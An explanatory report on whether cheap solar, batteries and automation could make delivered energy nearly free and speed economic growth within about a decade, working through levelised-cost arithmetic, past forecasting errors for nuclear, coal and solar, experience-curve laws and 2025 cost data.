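# Could cheap renewables and automation make energy nearly free and speed up growth in the near term?

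## What is claimed, and what would "nearly free" energy mean?

Energy abundance is the idea that energy could become so cheap and plentiful that it no longer limits what people and firms can do. The hope goes back at least to the early promoters of nuclear power, who talked of electricity "too cheap to meter", but today it rests mainly on solar panels and batteries. pv magazine's *Firm solar and storage costs fall to $54/MWh, says IRENA* (2026) reports figures from the International Renewable Energy Agency (IRENA), an intergovernmental body, showing that since 2010 the cost of installing a solar plant has fallen by 87% and the cost of battery storage by 93%. Some forecasters expect costs to keep falling, and expect robots and AI to do much of the work of building power plants. On that view, energy becomes nearly free within ten or fifteen years, and the economy grows faster as a result.

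### Two forecasts

In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, listed changes he thought probable by 2040 even if no very powerful AI arrived before then. To picture business as usual, he mostly extended existing trends. The first entry was that energy would be ten times cheaper. He expected solar costs, which had fallen for decades, to keep falling a little more slowly, and better storage to even out variations in supply. He recalled that extending the solar trend had given him about a 25-fold fall in cost, which he reduced to tenfold to be cautious.

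Readers objected to the inference from cheap solar panels to cheap energy. One pointed out that transmission and distribution, the wires that carry electricity from plant to customer, made up 13% and 31% of its cost, so free panels would still leave nearly half the bill. Another thought that cheaper energy would raise demand until something else ran short, perhaps metals or land, and guessed that the price would fall two- to threefold instead. Kokotajlo partly accepted the point about wires and narrowed the forecast to energy for training and running large neural networks, since data centres can be built wherever land is empty and sunny. He was less confident about powering houses, but thought a tenfold fall was probable there too.

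Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, has made a larger but vaguer claim. In *The Gentle Singularity* (2025), he forecast that intelligence and energy would become "wildly abundant" in the 2030s. He called them the fundamental limits on human progress, and thought that with plenty of both, plus good governance, people could in theory have anything else. He also expects the cost of AI to fall towards the cost of the electricity it uses, once machines build the data centres. He had told a US Senate hearing much the same in May 2025, adding that the abundance of AI "will be limited by the abundance of energy" (quoted in Luccioni, 2025, *AI Doesn't Need More Energy — It Needs Less Concentration of Power*).

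Altman's forecast is hard to test because he names no price. It is about the quantity of energy, which fits his other remarks. In an October 2025 interview, Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025), he discussed energy as the binding constraint on building chips. But energy can be scarce without costing its buyers much. Diamandis (2026), in *Everything in Tech Gets Faster. The Grid Doesn't*, cites an estimate by the energy investor Ramez Naam that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $50 billion to build, including $35 billion for chips, and that the cost of five years of energy is trivial by comparison. Naam says the big AI companies would happily pay double for power if they could have it tomorrow. If he is right, Kokotajlo's narrowed forecast could come true and save AI companies rather little, because getting more power soon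 matters more to them than a lower price.

Others treat nearly free energy as a goal rather than a forecast. According to a critical post on Legal Planet, *Too Cheap to Meter?* (2026), the American writer Matt Yglesias wants electricity too cheap to meter and "Limitless clean energy for everyone". The critic objects that Yglesias dismisses energy efficiency and imagines a world without scarcity, and therefore without economics. This dispute is about what to aim for, so changes in energy costs need not settle it.

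Kokotajlo and Altman also differ on growth. In his list, Kokotajlo put world output in 2040 at a bit less than twice its 2021 level, which means growth of under 3.7% a year, not far from the world economy's usual pace. So he expected energy to become ten times cheaper while the economy grew at about the same rate as before. Altman expects both abundance and a world that gets richer very quickly, but he attributes much of this to AI, and it is hard to say how much of the growth he credits to energy.

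### Four links in a chain

Put together, the full claim runs like this:

1. Generation gets cheap: new solar and wind plants produce electricity at a small fraction of today's cost.
2. Supply becomes reliable: storage and backup turn that output into electricity at any hour, without adding back most of the cost.
3. Customers pay less: the saving gets through the wires, the retailers and the taxes to the people and firms who use the power.
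4. The economy grows faster: cheaper energy lets firms produce more, or produce things that were not worth producing before.

Each link can fail while the others hold. Generation costs can stop falling for a while. IRENA's world average cost of power from new solar plants was $43 per megawatt-hour in 2024 (IRENA 2025) and $44 in 2025 (Dardour and Zamora 2026). (A megawatt-hour is a thousand of the kilowatt-hours on a household bill.) One flat year is little evidence against a trend of several decades, but the trend isn't guaranteed to continue. Reliability costs extra. Even in sunny regions, round-the-clock power from solar panels and batteries cost between $54 and $82 per megawatt-hour in 2025, according to IRENA figures reported by pv magazine.

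Household electricity prices in many countries have risen faster than incomes since 2019, according to the news site REGlobal's summary of a report from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy. Over roughly the same years, solar power with storage got much cheaper. One reason prices still rose may be that investment in grids has lagged behind investment in generation. Yearly investment in generation has grown by almost 70% since 2015, to $1 trillion, while spending on grids has grown at less than half that pace, to $400 billion. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage* links the gap to congestion, delayed connections and higher prices.

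As for growth, Kokotajlo's own list is an example of someone accepting cheap energy and not expecting a faster economy to follow.

### Power, energy and electricity

A kilowatt measures power, the rate at which something uses or produces energy. A kilowatt-hour measures an amount of energy, such as what a one-kilowatt heater uses in an hour. People buy power plants by the kilowatt and electricity by the kilowatt-hour, and a lot of confusion about cheap solar comes from mixing up the two prices.

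Running flat out, Naam's one-gigawatt data centre would draw 1,000 megawatts for 8,760 hours a year, or 8.76 million megawatt-hours. At an illustrative price of $60 per megawatt-hour, that electricity would cost about $526 million a year, or $2.6 billion over five years. This is about a twentieth of the $50 billion building cost, so "trivial" is a little strong, but electricity is still a small expense compared with construction. Altman put the average ChatGPT query in 2025 at 0.34 watt-hours, so one kilowatt-hour covers about 2,900 queries.

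Electricity makes up only about 23% of the energy consumed by final users, such as households, factories and vehicles. This figure comes from a September 2026 IEA report, covered by Das in *Cost-effective electrification could raise electricity share to 35 per cent by 2035*, and IRENA gives the same one in Electric Energy Online (2026). Most of the rest is fuel that people burn directly in engines, boilers and furnaces. Solar power doesn't lower the price of petrol, so it can make driving cheaper only for people who have bought electric cars. Both agencies describe 35% electricity by 2035 as something the world could reach with effort. So for most of the near term (here, the ten years to about 2036), even if electricity were free, people would still pay the going price of fuel for most of the energy they use.

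The 23% figure does understate electricity's importance, for two reasons. An electric motor wastes far less energy than a petrol engine, so a unit of electricity does more work than a unit of fuel. The IEA's latest annual outlook newly emphasises this by measuring "useful energy", according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*. Electricity is also used disproportionately in the sectors that produce the most value. The IEA found in 2025 that it was the key energy source for sectors making up more than 40% of world output.

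### What a solar plant's electricity costs

Analysts usually compare power plants by their levelised cost: all the costs of a plant over its life, divided by the electricity it produces. Baumgärtner and Farmer (2026), in *Will national renewable costs continue declining?*, write it in a form that is easy to use:

levelised cost = (investment per kW × yearly capital charge + yearly upkeep) ÷ yearly output per kW

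The investment covers everything the builder pays before the plant runs, from panels to permits. The capital charge is the share of that investment the owner must pay back to lenders and shareholders each year, including their return. Upkeep for a solar plant costs about 1% of the investment a year. The site affects output through the capacity factor, which is the plant's actual output as a share of what it would produce at full power all year.

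An illustrative solar plant costs $700 per kilowatt of capacity, close to the world average of $691 that IRENA reported for 2024. If the owner pays 7% of that each year for capital (about what a 25-year loan at 5% interest requires) and 1% for upkeep, the total is $56 a year per kilowatt. At a fairly sunny site, with a capacity factor of 20%, each kilowatt produces 1.75 megawatt-hours a year, so the electricity costs $32 per megawatt-hour, or 3.2 cents per kilowatt-hour.

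That $32 is an average cost. The marginal cost, the cost of producing one more megawatt-hour from an existing plant, is close to zero because the plant burns no fuel and its upkeep hardly depends on how much it runs. The owner of a gas plant, by contrast, has to buy more gas for every extra unit. Duprey (2026), in *Elon Musk Says 'Enormous, Free Fusion Reactor in the Sky' Will Supply…*, reports that Musk has described the sun as a vast fusion reactor that nobody has to pay for. That is a fair description of the sunlight, but the owner of the example plant owes $56 per kilowatt every year whether the plant sells 1.75 megawatt-hours or none. Selling everything at marginal cost would bring in almost nothing to cover that bill.

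Since nearly all the cost is capital, the cost of solar electricity depends heavily on interest rates. Doubling the capital charge from 7% to 14% (equivalent to interest of a bit over 13%) raises the cost of electricity from the same panels in the same field to $60 per megawatt-hour. At a charge of 10%, the cost is $44, which was the world average for new solar in 2025. Even with a 25-year loan at no interest, the electricity would cost $20, because the owner would still have to repay 4% of the loan each year and pay for upkeep.

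Baumgärtner and Farmer give typical ranges of 5% to 20% for the capital charge and 10% to 25% for solar capacity factors. At the extremes of both ranges, a $700 plant could produce electricity for $19 to $168 per megawatt-hour. Few real projects are at either extreme, but the range is wide enough to justify caution about any single figure for "the cost of solar".

The formula also implies that a tenfold fall in levelised cost would have to come from a lower initial investment. Output per kilowatt cannot rise much, because panels produce nothing at night, and Baumgärtner and Farmer found no long-term trend in national capacity factors. Capital charges fell by about 1% a year in most countries between the 1990s and 2020, but interest rates rose sharply from 2022. Upkeep moves roughly in line with the investment, so levelised cost falls in proportion to it. To get from $32 to $3.20 at the same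 site and with the same financing, the whole plant would have to cost $70 per kilowatt, including panels, mounting, labour, permits and grid connection.

The formula leaves out time of day, so a megawatt-hour at noon counts the same as one at midnight. Baumgärtner and Farmer acknowledge this criticism. Because of this omission, a low levelised cost shows only that electricity is cheap to generate, which is one link in the chain.

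### Four meanings of "nearly free"

People who say energy will be nearly free may mean any of four things.

"Nearly free" may mean *zero marginal cost*. The think tank RethinkX, for instance, emphasizes surplus solar and wind output at almost no marginal cost. Every solar and wind plant in the world already produces nearly free energy in this sense, yet people still pay for electricity, so this can't be the meaning the growth argument needs.

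People who predict nearly free energy may mean *cheap generation*, a levelised cost of a few dollars per megawatt-hour. Levelised cost is the average amount a plant's owner must earn per megawatt-hour to cover the plant's costs. Solar cost forecasts usually refer to this measure, and extrapolation supports this meaning of "nearly free" most directly. The wholesale price, which generators receive when they sell in bulk, can stay above or below the levelised cost for long periods.

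They may mean *cheap delivered power*. The delivered price is what a customer pays per unit, including wires, the retailer's costs and taxes. The objection to Kokotajlo's list fully applies here. If wires are 44% of the cost and don't get cheaper, making everything else free would cut the price to 44% of its old level, or by a factor of 2.3. Progress in solar panels alone can't cut it further, however fast it is.

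Or they may mean that energy becomes *a negligible share of spending* for a household, a firm or a country. This depends on how much energy people use as well as on its price. If the price falls to a tenth and consumption rises tenfold, spending doesn't change, though people get far more for their money. The share can also shrink without a fall in price if incomes grow and energy use doesn't. Energy is already close to a negligible share of costs for Naam's data centre at ordinary prices, but a lack of power still holds it back.

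From here on, "nearly free" means a delivered price at or below a tenth of today's. The delivered price is what people consider when deciding what to make, heat or drive. The factor of ten comes from Kokotajlo's forecast and is otherwise a matter of convenience. A fivefold fall would not meet this threshold, but it would still be one of the larger economic events of the century.

"Today's" prices are also an unusual baseline, because in 2026 the crisis in the Strait of Hormuz has caused what the IEA calls the "largest energy shock in history", as Evans reports. Some prices will presumably fall when the crisis ends, even if technology doesn't improve. But a tenfold threshold is large enough that the choice of baseline makes little difference. If a customer paid $150 per megawatt-hour before the crisis and pays $200 now, a tenth of the price is $15 or $20. Both are well below the $32 that the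 example plant needs, even before the costs of storage and delivery.

The date matters more than the baseline. Kokotajlo allowed 19 years for a tenfold fall, or about 11% a year. Baumgärtner and Farmer find that the investment cost of solar has fallen by an average of 12% a year since 1975. His original forecast therefore implied that the price of energy in general, including the cost of wires, would fall about as fast as the cost of building solar plants. To reach a tenth of today's level by 2036, delivered prices would have to fall by about 21% a year for ten years. If they fell by 12% a year, as solar's investment cost has, they would end the decade at a little over a quarter of today's level.

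## How accurate have past forecasts of energy costs been?

People have been forecasting energy costs for seventy years, and their record gives some idea of how far to trust a forecast for 2036. Some promised cheap power that never came, while others, mostly professional modellers, kept expecting solar power to stay expensive even as its cost fell sharply.

### "Too cheap to meter"

The phrase "too cheap to meter" comes from Lewis Strauss, then chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission. According to the Atlantic Council's *Is power ever too cheap to meter?*, he used it in a speech to science writers in New York on 16 September 1954, when no commercial nuclear plant was yet in service. Strauss expected that "our children will enjoy in their homes electrical energy too cheap to meter", that famine would become a matter of history and that people would live far longer, according to the passage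 reproduced on the history site All Our Yesterdays.

The nuclear industry has argued that Strauss meant fusion, not the fission that powers today's reactors. Thomas Wellock, historian of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, only partly accepts that defence in *"Too Cheap to Meter": A History of the Phrase*. He thinks Strauss did foresee a fission utopia, but stresses that Strauss was speaking for himself. Strauss told the audience that a serious government body ought not to make predictions, then made some as a private person. The speech seems to support the fission reading. Just before the famous line, Strauss listed "unlimited power" among the results of "15 short years", and physicists had discovered fission only about 15 years before the 1954 speech.

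Taken literally, "too cheap to meter" doesn't have to mean free. A supplier with large fixed costs and tiny running costs could stop metering and charge everyone a flat fee, which might be high.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, found that the cost of US nuclear electricity had generally risen two- to threefold over the period they charted. They also found that expert forecasts of US nuclear costs had been too low by a factor of about three for several decades, so Strauss was one of many optimists. The estimates of Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition*, imply that the cost rose by about 15% each time cumulative nuclear output doubled. They attribute this largely to what societies learned about the risks, which led to stricter safety standards and higher interest rates. For their own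 forecasts they generously assumed that the rise had stopped at $90 per megawatt-hour, about twice the 2025 average for new solar plants.

### Coal power's seventy good years

Coal power is a more worrying precedent for solar than nuclear power is, because coal power had a long run of falling costs and nuclear power never did. *Historical Costs of Coal-Fired Electricity and Implications for the Future* (McNerney, Farmer and Trancik, 2010) reconstructs the cost of US coal power from 1882 to 2006. In 2006 money, it fell from about 30 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 3 cents in 1970.

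More than half of that fall came from higher efficiency. The earliest plants converted less than 3% of the energy in coal into electricity, and by the 1960s the average plant converted about a third. Another quarter of the fall came from running plants for more of the year, and about an eighth from cheaper construction.

Then progress stopped. The average efficiency of US coal plants has stayed at 32–34% ever since, partly because the steam cycle of a typical modern plant has a theoretical limit of around 46% and real boilers and turbines lose some of that. The cost of building a plant doubled between 1970 and 1987. Pollution controls explain part of the increase (sulphur scrubbers added about 15% and cooling towers about 6%), but economists who have studied it can't explain a large part of the rest. Fuel costs rose 70% between 1970 and 1974 alone. By 2006 coal power cost nearly 5 cents per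 kilowatt-hour.

Someone in 1970 who extended the trend of the previous 68 years, a fall of a little over 3% a year, would have forecast about 0.9 cents for 2006. That forecast would have been wrong by more than a factor of five, though it was based on a record of progress about as long as solar power's today.

McNerney and colleagues conclude that the price of coal sets a fluctuating floor under the cost of coal power, because even a cheap plant needs fuel. Solar plants have no fuel bill, so this floor doesn't apply to them. The reversal in construction costs is harder to dismiss, since solar plants also need builders, permits and loans.

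### Forecasts that were too gloomy

Forecasters of solar power mostly made the opposite mistake and expected costs to fall too slowly. Governments use integrated assessment models, large computer models of the economy, the energy system and the climate, to help compare climate policies. Way and colleagues collected 2,905 projections from nine teams that run these models. Each projection was for the yearly fall in the cost of building solar plants between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and every one was below 6%, but the actual fall was 15% a year. The teams were this far off even though they reported the projections in 2014, several years into the period.

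A solar plant cost about $4,000 per kilowatt in 2011 (in 2020 dollars). If that cost had fallen by 2.6% a year, it would have been about $3,160 in 2020, and if it had fallen by 6% a year, about $2,300. The actual world average in 2020 was $883.

Many of the models also included a floor cost, below which the modellers assumed solar could never fall. Way and colleagues list 22 such floors from studies published between 1997 and 2020. Ten of them were above the actual cost in 2020. One study from 2014 used a floor of $2,626 per kilowatt when the average plant already cost $2,393.

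Many of these models choose the cheapest mix of technologies with perfect knowledge of the future. If a technology gets cheaper as people build more of it, such a model tends to build a huge amount of it at once. Modellers added floor costs and limits on the speed of construction to prevent this, but nobody knew the right limits, and the guesses all pushed the results in the same direction.

The IEA made a similar mistake about quantities. An examination of its *World Energy Outlook* reports since 1993, covered in pv magazine's *IEA's World Energy Outlook systemically underestimates solar PV development* (2025), found that even their most progressive scenarios vastly underestimated solar. Some examples:

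- In 2000 the agency expected the world to have 18 gigawatts of solar capacity in total by 2020, according to Energy Bulletin. In 2020 alone the world added 280 gigawatts of renewable capacity, mainly wind and solar, as reported by Evans (2021), in *'Exceptional new normal'*.
- After a record 153 gigawatts of new renewables in 2015, it forecast 148 for 2016, 134 for 2017 and 131 for 2018, according to Carbon Brief's *How have IEA renewable forecasts changed*. Evans's figures imply about 193 gigawatts in 2019.
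- In 2018 its main scenario had yearly solar additions shrinking to 90 gigawatts by 2035 (pv magazine's *IEA versus the reality of solar PV* (2018) covered the reaction). By 2025 they were approaching 600.

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey shows in *A quick investigation of solar PV projections* that each year the agency raised its starting point to match what builders had just installed, then drew a flat line from there, hardly ever adjusting the slope.

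Many of these numbers are scenarios, which show what would follow from certain policies and assumptions, rather than predictions. But the 2016–2018 figures can fairly be judged as predictions, because they come from a medium-term market report that the agency presented as a forecast. Lately the errors have been less one-sided. The agency raised its wind and solar forecast by 25% within six months in 2021, and in 2025 it cut its renewables forecast for 2025–30 by 5%, mostly because it expected less solar, as pv magazine's *IEA lowers 2025-30 forecast for solar growth* (2025) reports.

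### Wright's law and Moore's law

If experts and large models do so badly, perhaps a simple rule can do better. There are two main candidates.

Wright's law takes its name from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing. It holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, meaning everything that manufacturers have ever made:

cost = A × (cumulative production)^(−w)

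Moore's law, in its general form, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each year:

cost = B × e^(−m × years)

Here A and B set the starting level, while w and m measure how fast costs fall. (The original Moore's law was about the number of transistors on a chip.)

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues estimated w for solar panels at 0.38 in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017). Each doubling of cumulative production therefore multiplies the cost by 2^(−0.38), or 0.77, a 23% fall. A panel that costs $100 today would cost $77 after one doubling, $59 after two and $45 after three.

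Over the same four decades, cumulative production of panels grew at a continuous rate of about 0.32 a year, so it doubled roughly every 2.2 years. Multiplying 0.38 by 0.32 gives a decline in cost of about 0.12 a year. Lafond and colleagues got the same figure when they ignored production and measured the yearly decline directly.

That agreement arises because Wright's law turns into Moore's law, with m = w × r, when cumulative production grows exponentially at rate r. Cumulative production tends to grow very smoothly, because one good or bad year barely changes the running total. So as long as an industry keeps growing exponentially, we can't tell from its history whether costs fall because people make more or because time passes.

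Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when production growth slows. Suppose panel production stops growing for ten years. After a long period of growth at the old rate, cumulative production equals about three years of current output, so ten more years would multiply it by a little over four. Under Wright's law, those roughly two doublings would cut the cost by 42%. Under Moore's law, cost depends only on time, so it would still fall by 70%.

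Annual solar installations could plausibly stop growing. The IEA expects the world to install about 3,600 gigawatts of solar between 2025 and 2030, which averages 600 gigawatts a year, about the same as in 2025. The agency has wrongly forecast flat installations many times before. If it is right this time, solar costs will fall more slowly than in the past, unless they follow Moore's law and fall at a steady rate over time regardless of how much is installed.

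US military production in the Second World War offers a way to separate the effect of production on costs from the effect of time. The government ordered tanks and aircraft to win the war, not because they were getting cheaper, and production rose sharply and then collapsed instead of growing exponentially. Way and colleagues report that a study of this episode attributed roughly half the fall in costs to production and half to a general trend over time. If solar panels behaved the same way, which is far from certain, ten years of constant production would cut their cost by about 58%.

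Under either law, a tenfold fall in costs would be slow. If costs fall 23% with each doubling of cumulative production, a tenfold fall takes almost nine doublings, which would bring cumulative production to about 430 times today's level. At the historical growth rate, that would take 19 years, the same time Kokotajlo allowed in 2021.

### Testing the laws on the past

Farmer and Lafond tested how well past cost trends predict later costs, which is a harder test than fitting a line to old data. They used 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and many industrial chemicals. For each one, they chose a past date, calculated the average yearly change in cost over the previous six years and extended it by up to 20 years, without using any later data. Repeating this for every possible date gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with the actual costs.

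They also worked out how large the errors ought to be if costs follow a steady trend with random shocks each year. For a forecast h years ahead, based on n yearly changes, the average squared error should grow in proportion to

h + h²/n

The h term reflects shocks that accumulate over time. The h²/n term reflects uncertainty about the trend, which the forecaster has only estimated, and a small error in the slope matters more the further the line extends. With n = 5, h + h²/n equals 1.2 at one year, 30 at ten years and 100 at twenty. The typical error scales with the square root of these values, so on a logarithmic scale it should be about nine times as large for a twenty-year forecast as for a one-year forecast.

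The real errors grew with time in this way, although the squared errors were about twice as large as this simple version implies. Good and bad years tend to come in runs, and the formula fitted well once Farmer and Lafond allowed for that. They found no clear bias up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that, progress was slightly slower than forecast, so extending a cost curve to 2050 may give costs that are too low.

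Farmer and Lafond had data on 33 yearly changes in solar panel prices, which fell by about 10% a year on average, with large swings around that average. Applying their formula to these numbers gives about a 4% chance that panel prices fall tenfold over ten years, and about an 8% chance that they don't fall at all. These odds apply to panels, which are only part of the cost of a solar plant.

Lafond and colleagues then ran the same kind of test on Wright's law, using 51 of these technologies. It did only slightly better than Moore's law, and the two tended to miss in the same direction by similar amounts. The test also favored Wright's law by using the true future production figures, which a real forecaster wouldn't have. That is a big advantage, considering how badly the IEA forecast solar installation. The researchers consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate for predicting the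 cost in a particular year under business as usual.

### Did the researchers pick the winners afterwards?

This evidence may look favourable partly because it comes from technologies that got cheaper. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs showed no statistically significant improvement. They chose which ones to drop using each technology's full history, including the years they then set out to "forecast".

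The filter removed a disproportionate share of the energy technologies. Of the ten in the original list, it kept only solar panels, concentrating solar power, wind turbines and geothermal power. It dropped nuclear power, crude oil, petrol, gas turbines, gas pipelines and Brazilian ethanol. The original 66 technologies weren't a random sample either, since they came mainly from published studies, and people tend to publish learning curves for technologies that show learning. Lafond and colleagues warn of a probable "strong sample bias" in their own data. Way and colleagues add that most technologies don't get cheaper after inflation.

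The reply is that forecasters need to know whether technologies that are already improving tend to keep improving, not how a random technology will do. Solar panels have been getting cheaper since the 1950s, and the test results for such technologies look good. The measured errors also reflect sharp breaks in trend, because the data include several. At least one successful forecast was made in advance. In 2010, Farmer and a colleague published a Wright's law forecast of solar costs in 2020, and according to Way and colleagues it was far more accurate than any projection from the IEA or the integrated assessment models.

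This answers most of the objection, but a filter that looks at the whole history will tend to remove technologies that improved for a while and then stalled, which are the cases that would count against the method. Coal power in 1970 was an improving technology by any reasonable test. The true chance of a stall is therefore probably somewhat higher than the published ranges imply. More tests by other people would also be reassuring, since J. Doyne Farmer is an author of all four of these studies, including the one on coal.

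### The 2022 forecast so far

Way and colleagues used Wright's law to forecast the costs of solar, wind, batteries and electrolysers (machines that make hydrogen from water) under different rates of construction. In their solar forecast, the levelised cost starts at $57 per megawatt-hour in 2020 and falls by 20% with each doubling of cumulative solar generation.

Data for 2025 allow a rough check of the forecast. If cumulative generation tripled between 2020 and 2025, which takes growth of about 25% a year, the formula gives $40 for 2025. IRENA's average for new plants that year was $44. IRENA normally reports in the latest year's dollars, and US prices have risen by a little over 20% since 2020, so this is about $36 in 2020 dollars. The 2.6% annual decline that the earlier modelling teams projected on average would have given $50.

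The forecast has held up and, if anything, slightly underestimated the fall in costs. But this is a weak test, because the formula's margin of error is wide. With the volatility that Way and colleagues estimated for solar, the one-standard-deviation range over five years is about $30 to $54, which includes even the pessimistic figure of $50. The pause between 2024 and 2025 is also well within the normal range.

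In a scenario where the world builds clean energy quickly, their 95% range for the cost of solar in 2050 is about $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour. Solar generation would be nearly free at the bottom of that range and would cost about what it does now at the top.

### Equipment is easier to forecast than energy prices

These successful forecasts were all about equipment or the cost of electricity from one kind of plant. The claim that energy could become nearly free is about the price people pay, and forecasts of that price have a much weaker record.

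Engineers have become much better at finding and extracting oil, gas and coal over the past century, but companies used up the easy deposits first and had to move on to harder ones. These effects have roughly cancelled out. Way and colleagues find that, after inflation, fuel prices are similar to those of 140 years ago, with large swings and no long-term trend. They forecast fuel prices by assuming that prices fluctuate and gradually return towards their long-run average, rather than by applying Wright's law. This gives an oil price between $20 and $110 a barrel in 2050. Such a method can give a sensible range, but it can't predict a particular shock such as this year's crisis in the Strait of Hormuz.

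Electricity prices also include the cost of the networks that deliver the power. Way and colleagues couldn't find enough historical data to estimate a trend in this cost, so they assumed that it would stay constant per unit of electricity. That is reasonable, but it means that their method doesn't forecast a part of the bill that came to 44% in the example put to Kokotajlo.

Even if solar is cheap, the cost of the rest of the energy system can keep the total bill high. In their scenario with fast construction, they expect the world's energy system to cost about $5.9 trillion a year in 2050, including $670 billion for electricity networks. If the world sticks with fossil fuels, they expect the same energy services to cost $6.3 trillion. The saving is only about 6%, even though these cost forecasts are among the most optimistic in the field and have a good record.

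## What do solar, wind and batteries cost now, and how far could costs fall?

The average new solar farm in 2025 cost 6% less to build than a year earlier, but its electricity cost the same. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025*, IRENA's yearly survey (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), attributes this to more expensive capital and slightly lower capacity factors at new plants.

These are the averages from Dardour and colleagues for plants that opened in 2025, in 2025 dollars:

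| | World | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar farm, $ per kilowatt | 667 | 533 | 1,180 |
| Solar electricity, $ per megawatt-hour | 44 | 36 | 62 |
| Onshore wind farm, $ per kilowatt | 976 | 789 | 1,668 |
| Onshore wind electricity, $ per megawatt-hour | 33 | 27 | 40 |

The world averages weight each plant by size, so they mostly reflect costs in China, which built about 62% of the new large solar farms and three quarters of the new onshore wind. Without China, electricity averaged $55 per megawatt-hour from solar and $51 from wind. Costs vary more between individual solar farms than between countries. The cheapest twentieth of solar farms cost less than $383 per kilowatt to build, and the most expensive twentieth cost more than $1,211.

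Panels are now a minor part of the cost of building a solar farm. In early 2026, panel prices in Europe ranged from $70 per kilowatt for the lowest grade to $250 for bifacial panels, which collect light on both sides. Dardour and colleagues also report that, across a range of countries, panels and inverters (which convert the panels' current into the kind the grid uses) made up an average of 35% of a solar farm's cost. Mounting, cables and other hardware made up 27%, installation 18%, and soft costs such as permits, design and profit margins another 18%. Even if panels were free, a solar farm would therefore still cost at least 65% as much on average.

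Battery costs have been falling much faster. A large battery that can run at full power for four hours cost about $140 per kilowatt-hour of storage capacity in 2025, including installation. That was nearly 30% less than in 2024 and around 95% less than in 2010. In China the cost was below $70. The buyer pays this once for each kilowatt-hour the battery can hold, and can then charge and discharge it thousands of times.

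More than 90% of the large renewable projects that opened in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant in the same market. Some of that advantage came from gas plants becoming more expensive, because a turbine shortage roughly doubled the cost of building one in the United States, to about $2,400 per kilowatt. Rising gas-plant costs make solar more competitive without making it cheaper, so they don't bring nearly free energy any closer.

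### Where prices have risen

The cost of building a solar farm rose 9% in the United States in 2025, which Dardour and colleagues attribute to import tariffs and supply-chain pressures. It rose 40% in Germany, to $850 per kilowatt, because the rest of the installation cost more even though panels got cheaper. It also rose 28% in Poland and 23% in Italy. The world average still fell because costs dropped by at least 10% in six of the fifteen largest markets, including China.

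Chinese policy has started to push solar panel prices up. Prices fell by about two thirds between 2022 and 2024, mainly because Chinese firms had built far too many factories. By 2025, many of these firms were selling panels at or below the cost of production. The government then pressed the industry to cut output. In April 2026 it also ended a 9% tax refund on exported panels, which raised prices abroad.

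The rising price of silver, which solar cells contain, has also pushed up costs. The average price of cells rose from 4.3 cents per watt in 2025 to 5.8 cents in early 2026. This 35% increase adds only $15 per kilowatt, or about 2% of the cost of an average solar farm. Copper, aluminium, polymers and shipping have become more expensive too.

Wind turbines outside China cost 14% more in 2025 than in 2024, according to an index from the research firm BloombergNEF that Dardour and colleagues cite. Manufacturers raised prices to try to restore their profits. BloombergNEF also expected Chinese battery prices to stay high through at least the first half of 2026 because of metal costs and the loss of export rebates.

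The price rises so far are small compared with the falls of the previous decade. But when a manufacturer sells below cost, its shareholders pay part of the customer's bill, and that part of the price drop isn't technical progress. Cost-cutting may also have reduced quality. Dardour and colleagues summarise factory audits by the testing company Kiwa, which found more serious faults in newer manufacturing regions than in established ones. If a plant lasted 15 years instead of 25, its electricity would cost about 31% more at 5% interest, because the owner would have less time to recover the investment.

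### Splitting the cost into its parts

Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast the cost of each part of a plant separately, because a forecast for the whole plant can go wrong if one part gets cheaper and another doesn't. They collected about 20,000 data points, going back up to 70 years, and converted all the costs to 2020 dollars. The data cover 65 countries for solar and 68 for onshore wind, but rich countries are over-represented.

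The paper divides the investment into the price of the panel or turbine and the balance-of-system cost, which covers everything else: mounting, wiring, labour, land, permits and grid connection. Few countries publish the balance-of-system cost, so the paper mostly calculates it by subtracting the price of the panels or turbines from the total.

Solar panel and balance-of-system costs have both fallen by about 12% a year. Solar balance-of-system costs fell roughly 22% each time the world's solar capacity doubled, almost the same as for panels. Wind turbine costs have fallen by about 4% a year since 1980, but wind's average balance-of-system cost hasn't fallen in almost three decades.

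Baumgärtner and Farmer suggest a plausible reason. Panels have stayed about the same size, so crews repeat the same simple job and get better at it. Wind turbines became cheaper largely by becoming bigger, which made them harder to install.

The solar result matters a great deal for the claim that energy will be nearly free. The usual objection is that panels get cheaper while steel, wages and permits don't, and for solar farms this has been wrong for a long time. But the evidence is thinner than 20,000 data points would suggest:

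- Data on solar's balance-of-system costs begin only in 2000 and cover 42 countries. Costs in those countries move together so closely that, statistically, they amount to about five independent histories.
- The subtraction uses a single world price for panels. Where tariffs make panels more expensive, the extra cost therefore shows up under balance of system.
- Baumgärtner and Farmer tested their forecasts of how countries differ from the world average, but not the world trends themselves, because those series are too short. They rely instead on earlier tests of Wright's law and Moore's law on other technologies.

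So there is really one world trend, about 25 years long, and it has been steep.

### Solar in 2030, 2036 and 2050

A cost that falls by 12% a year halves in about 5.4 years and falls by 90% in about 18. At that rate, the cost of solar electricity would fall from $44 per megawatt-hour in 2025 to about $4.40 in 2043 and $1.80 in 2050.

Baumgärtner and Farmer forecast a much smaller fall, to a median of about $8 in 2050 in 2020 dollars, or roughly $10 in 2025 dollars. They describe the forecast as Moore's law, the old trend carried forward, but according to their methods section, they used Wright's law and assumed that solar capacity grows by 30% a year. At their estimated learning rate, that growth lowers costs by about 9% a year. The 12% trend comes from decades when cumulative panel production grew faster, by about 38% a year.

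Their starting point probably explains the rest. Their average solar cost across countries in 2022, which they don't state, was $97, more than double IRENA's figure for 2025. This is a simple average, so Luxembourg would count as much as China. If the cost falls by about 8.5% a year from $97 in 2022, it reaches $48 in 2030, $28 in 2036 and $8 in 2050. That path is already too high as a forecast for the average new solar plant, since new plants averaged about $36 in 2025 in the same 2020 dollars.

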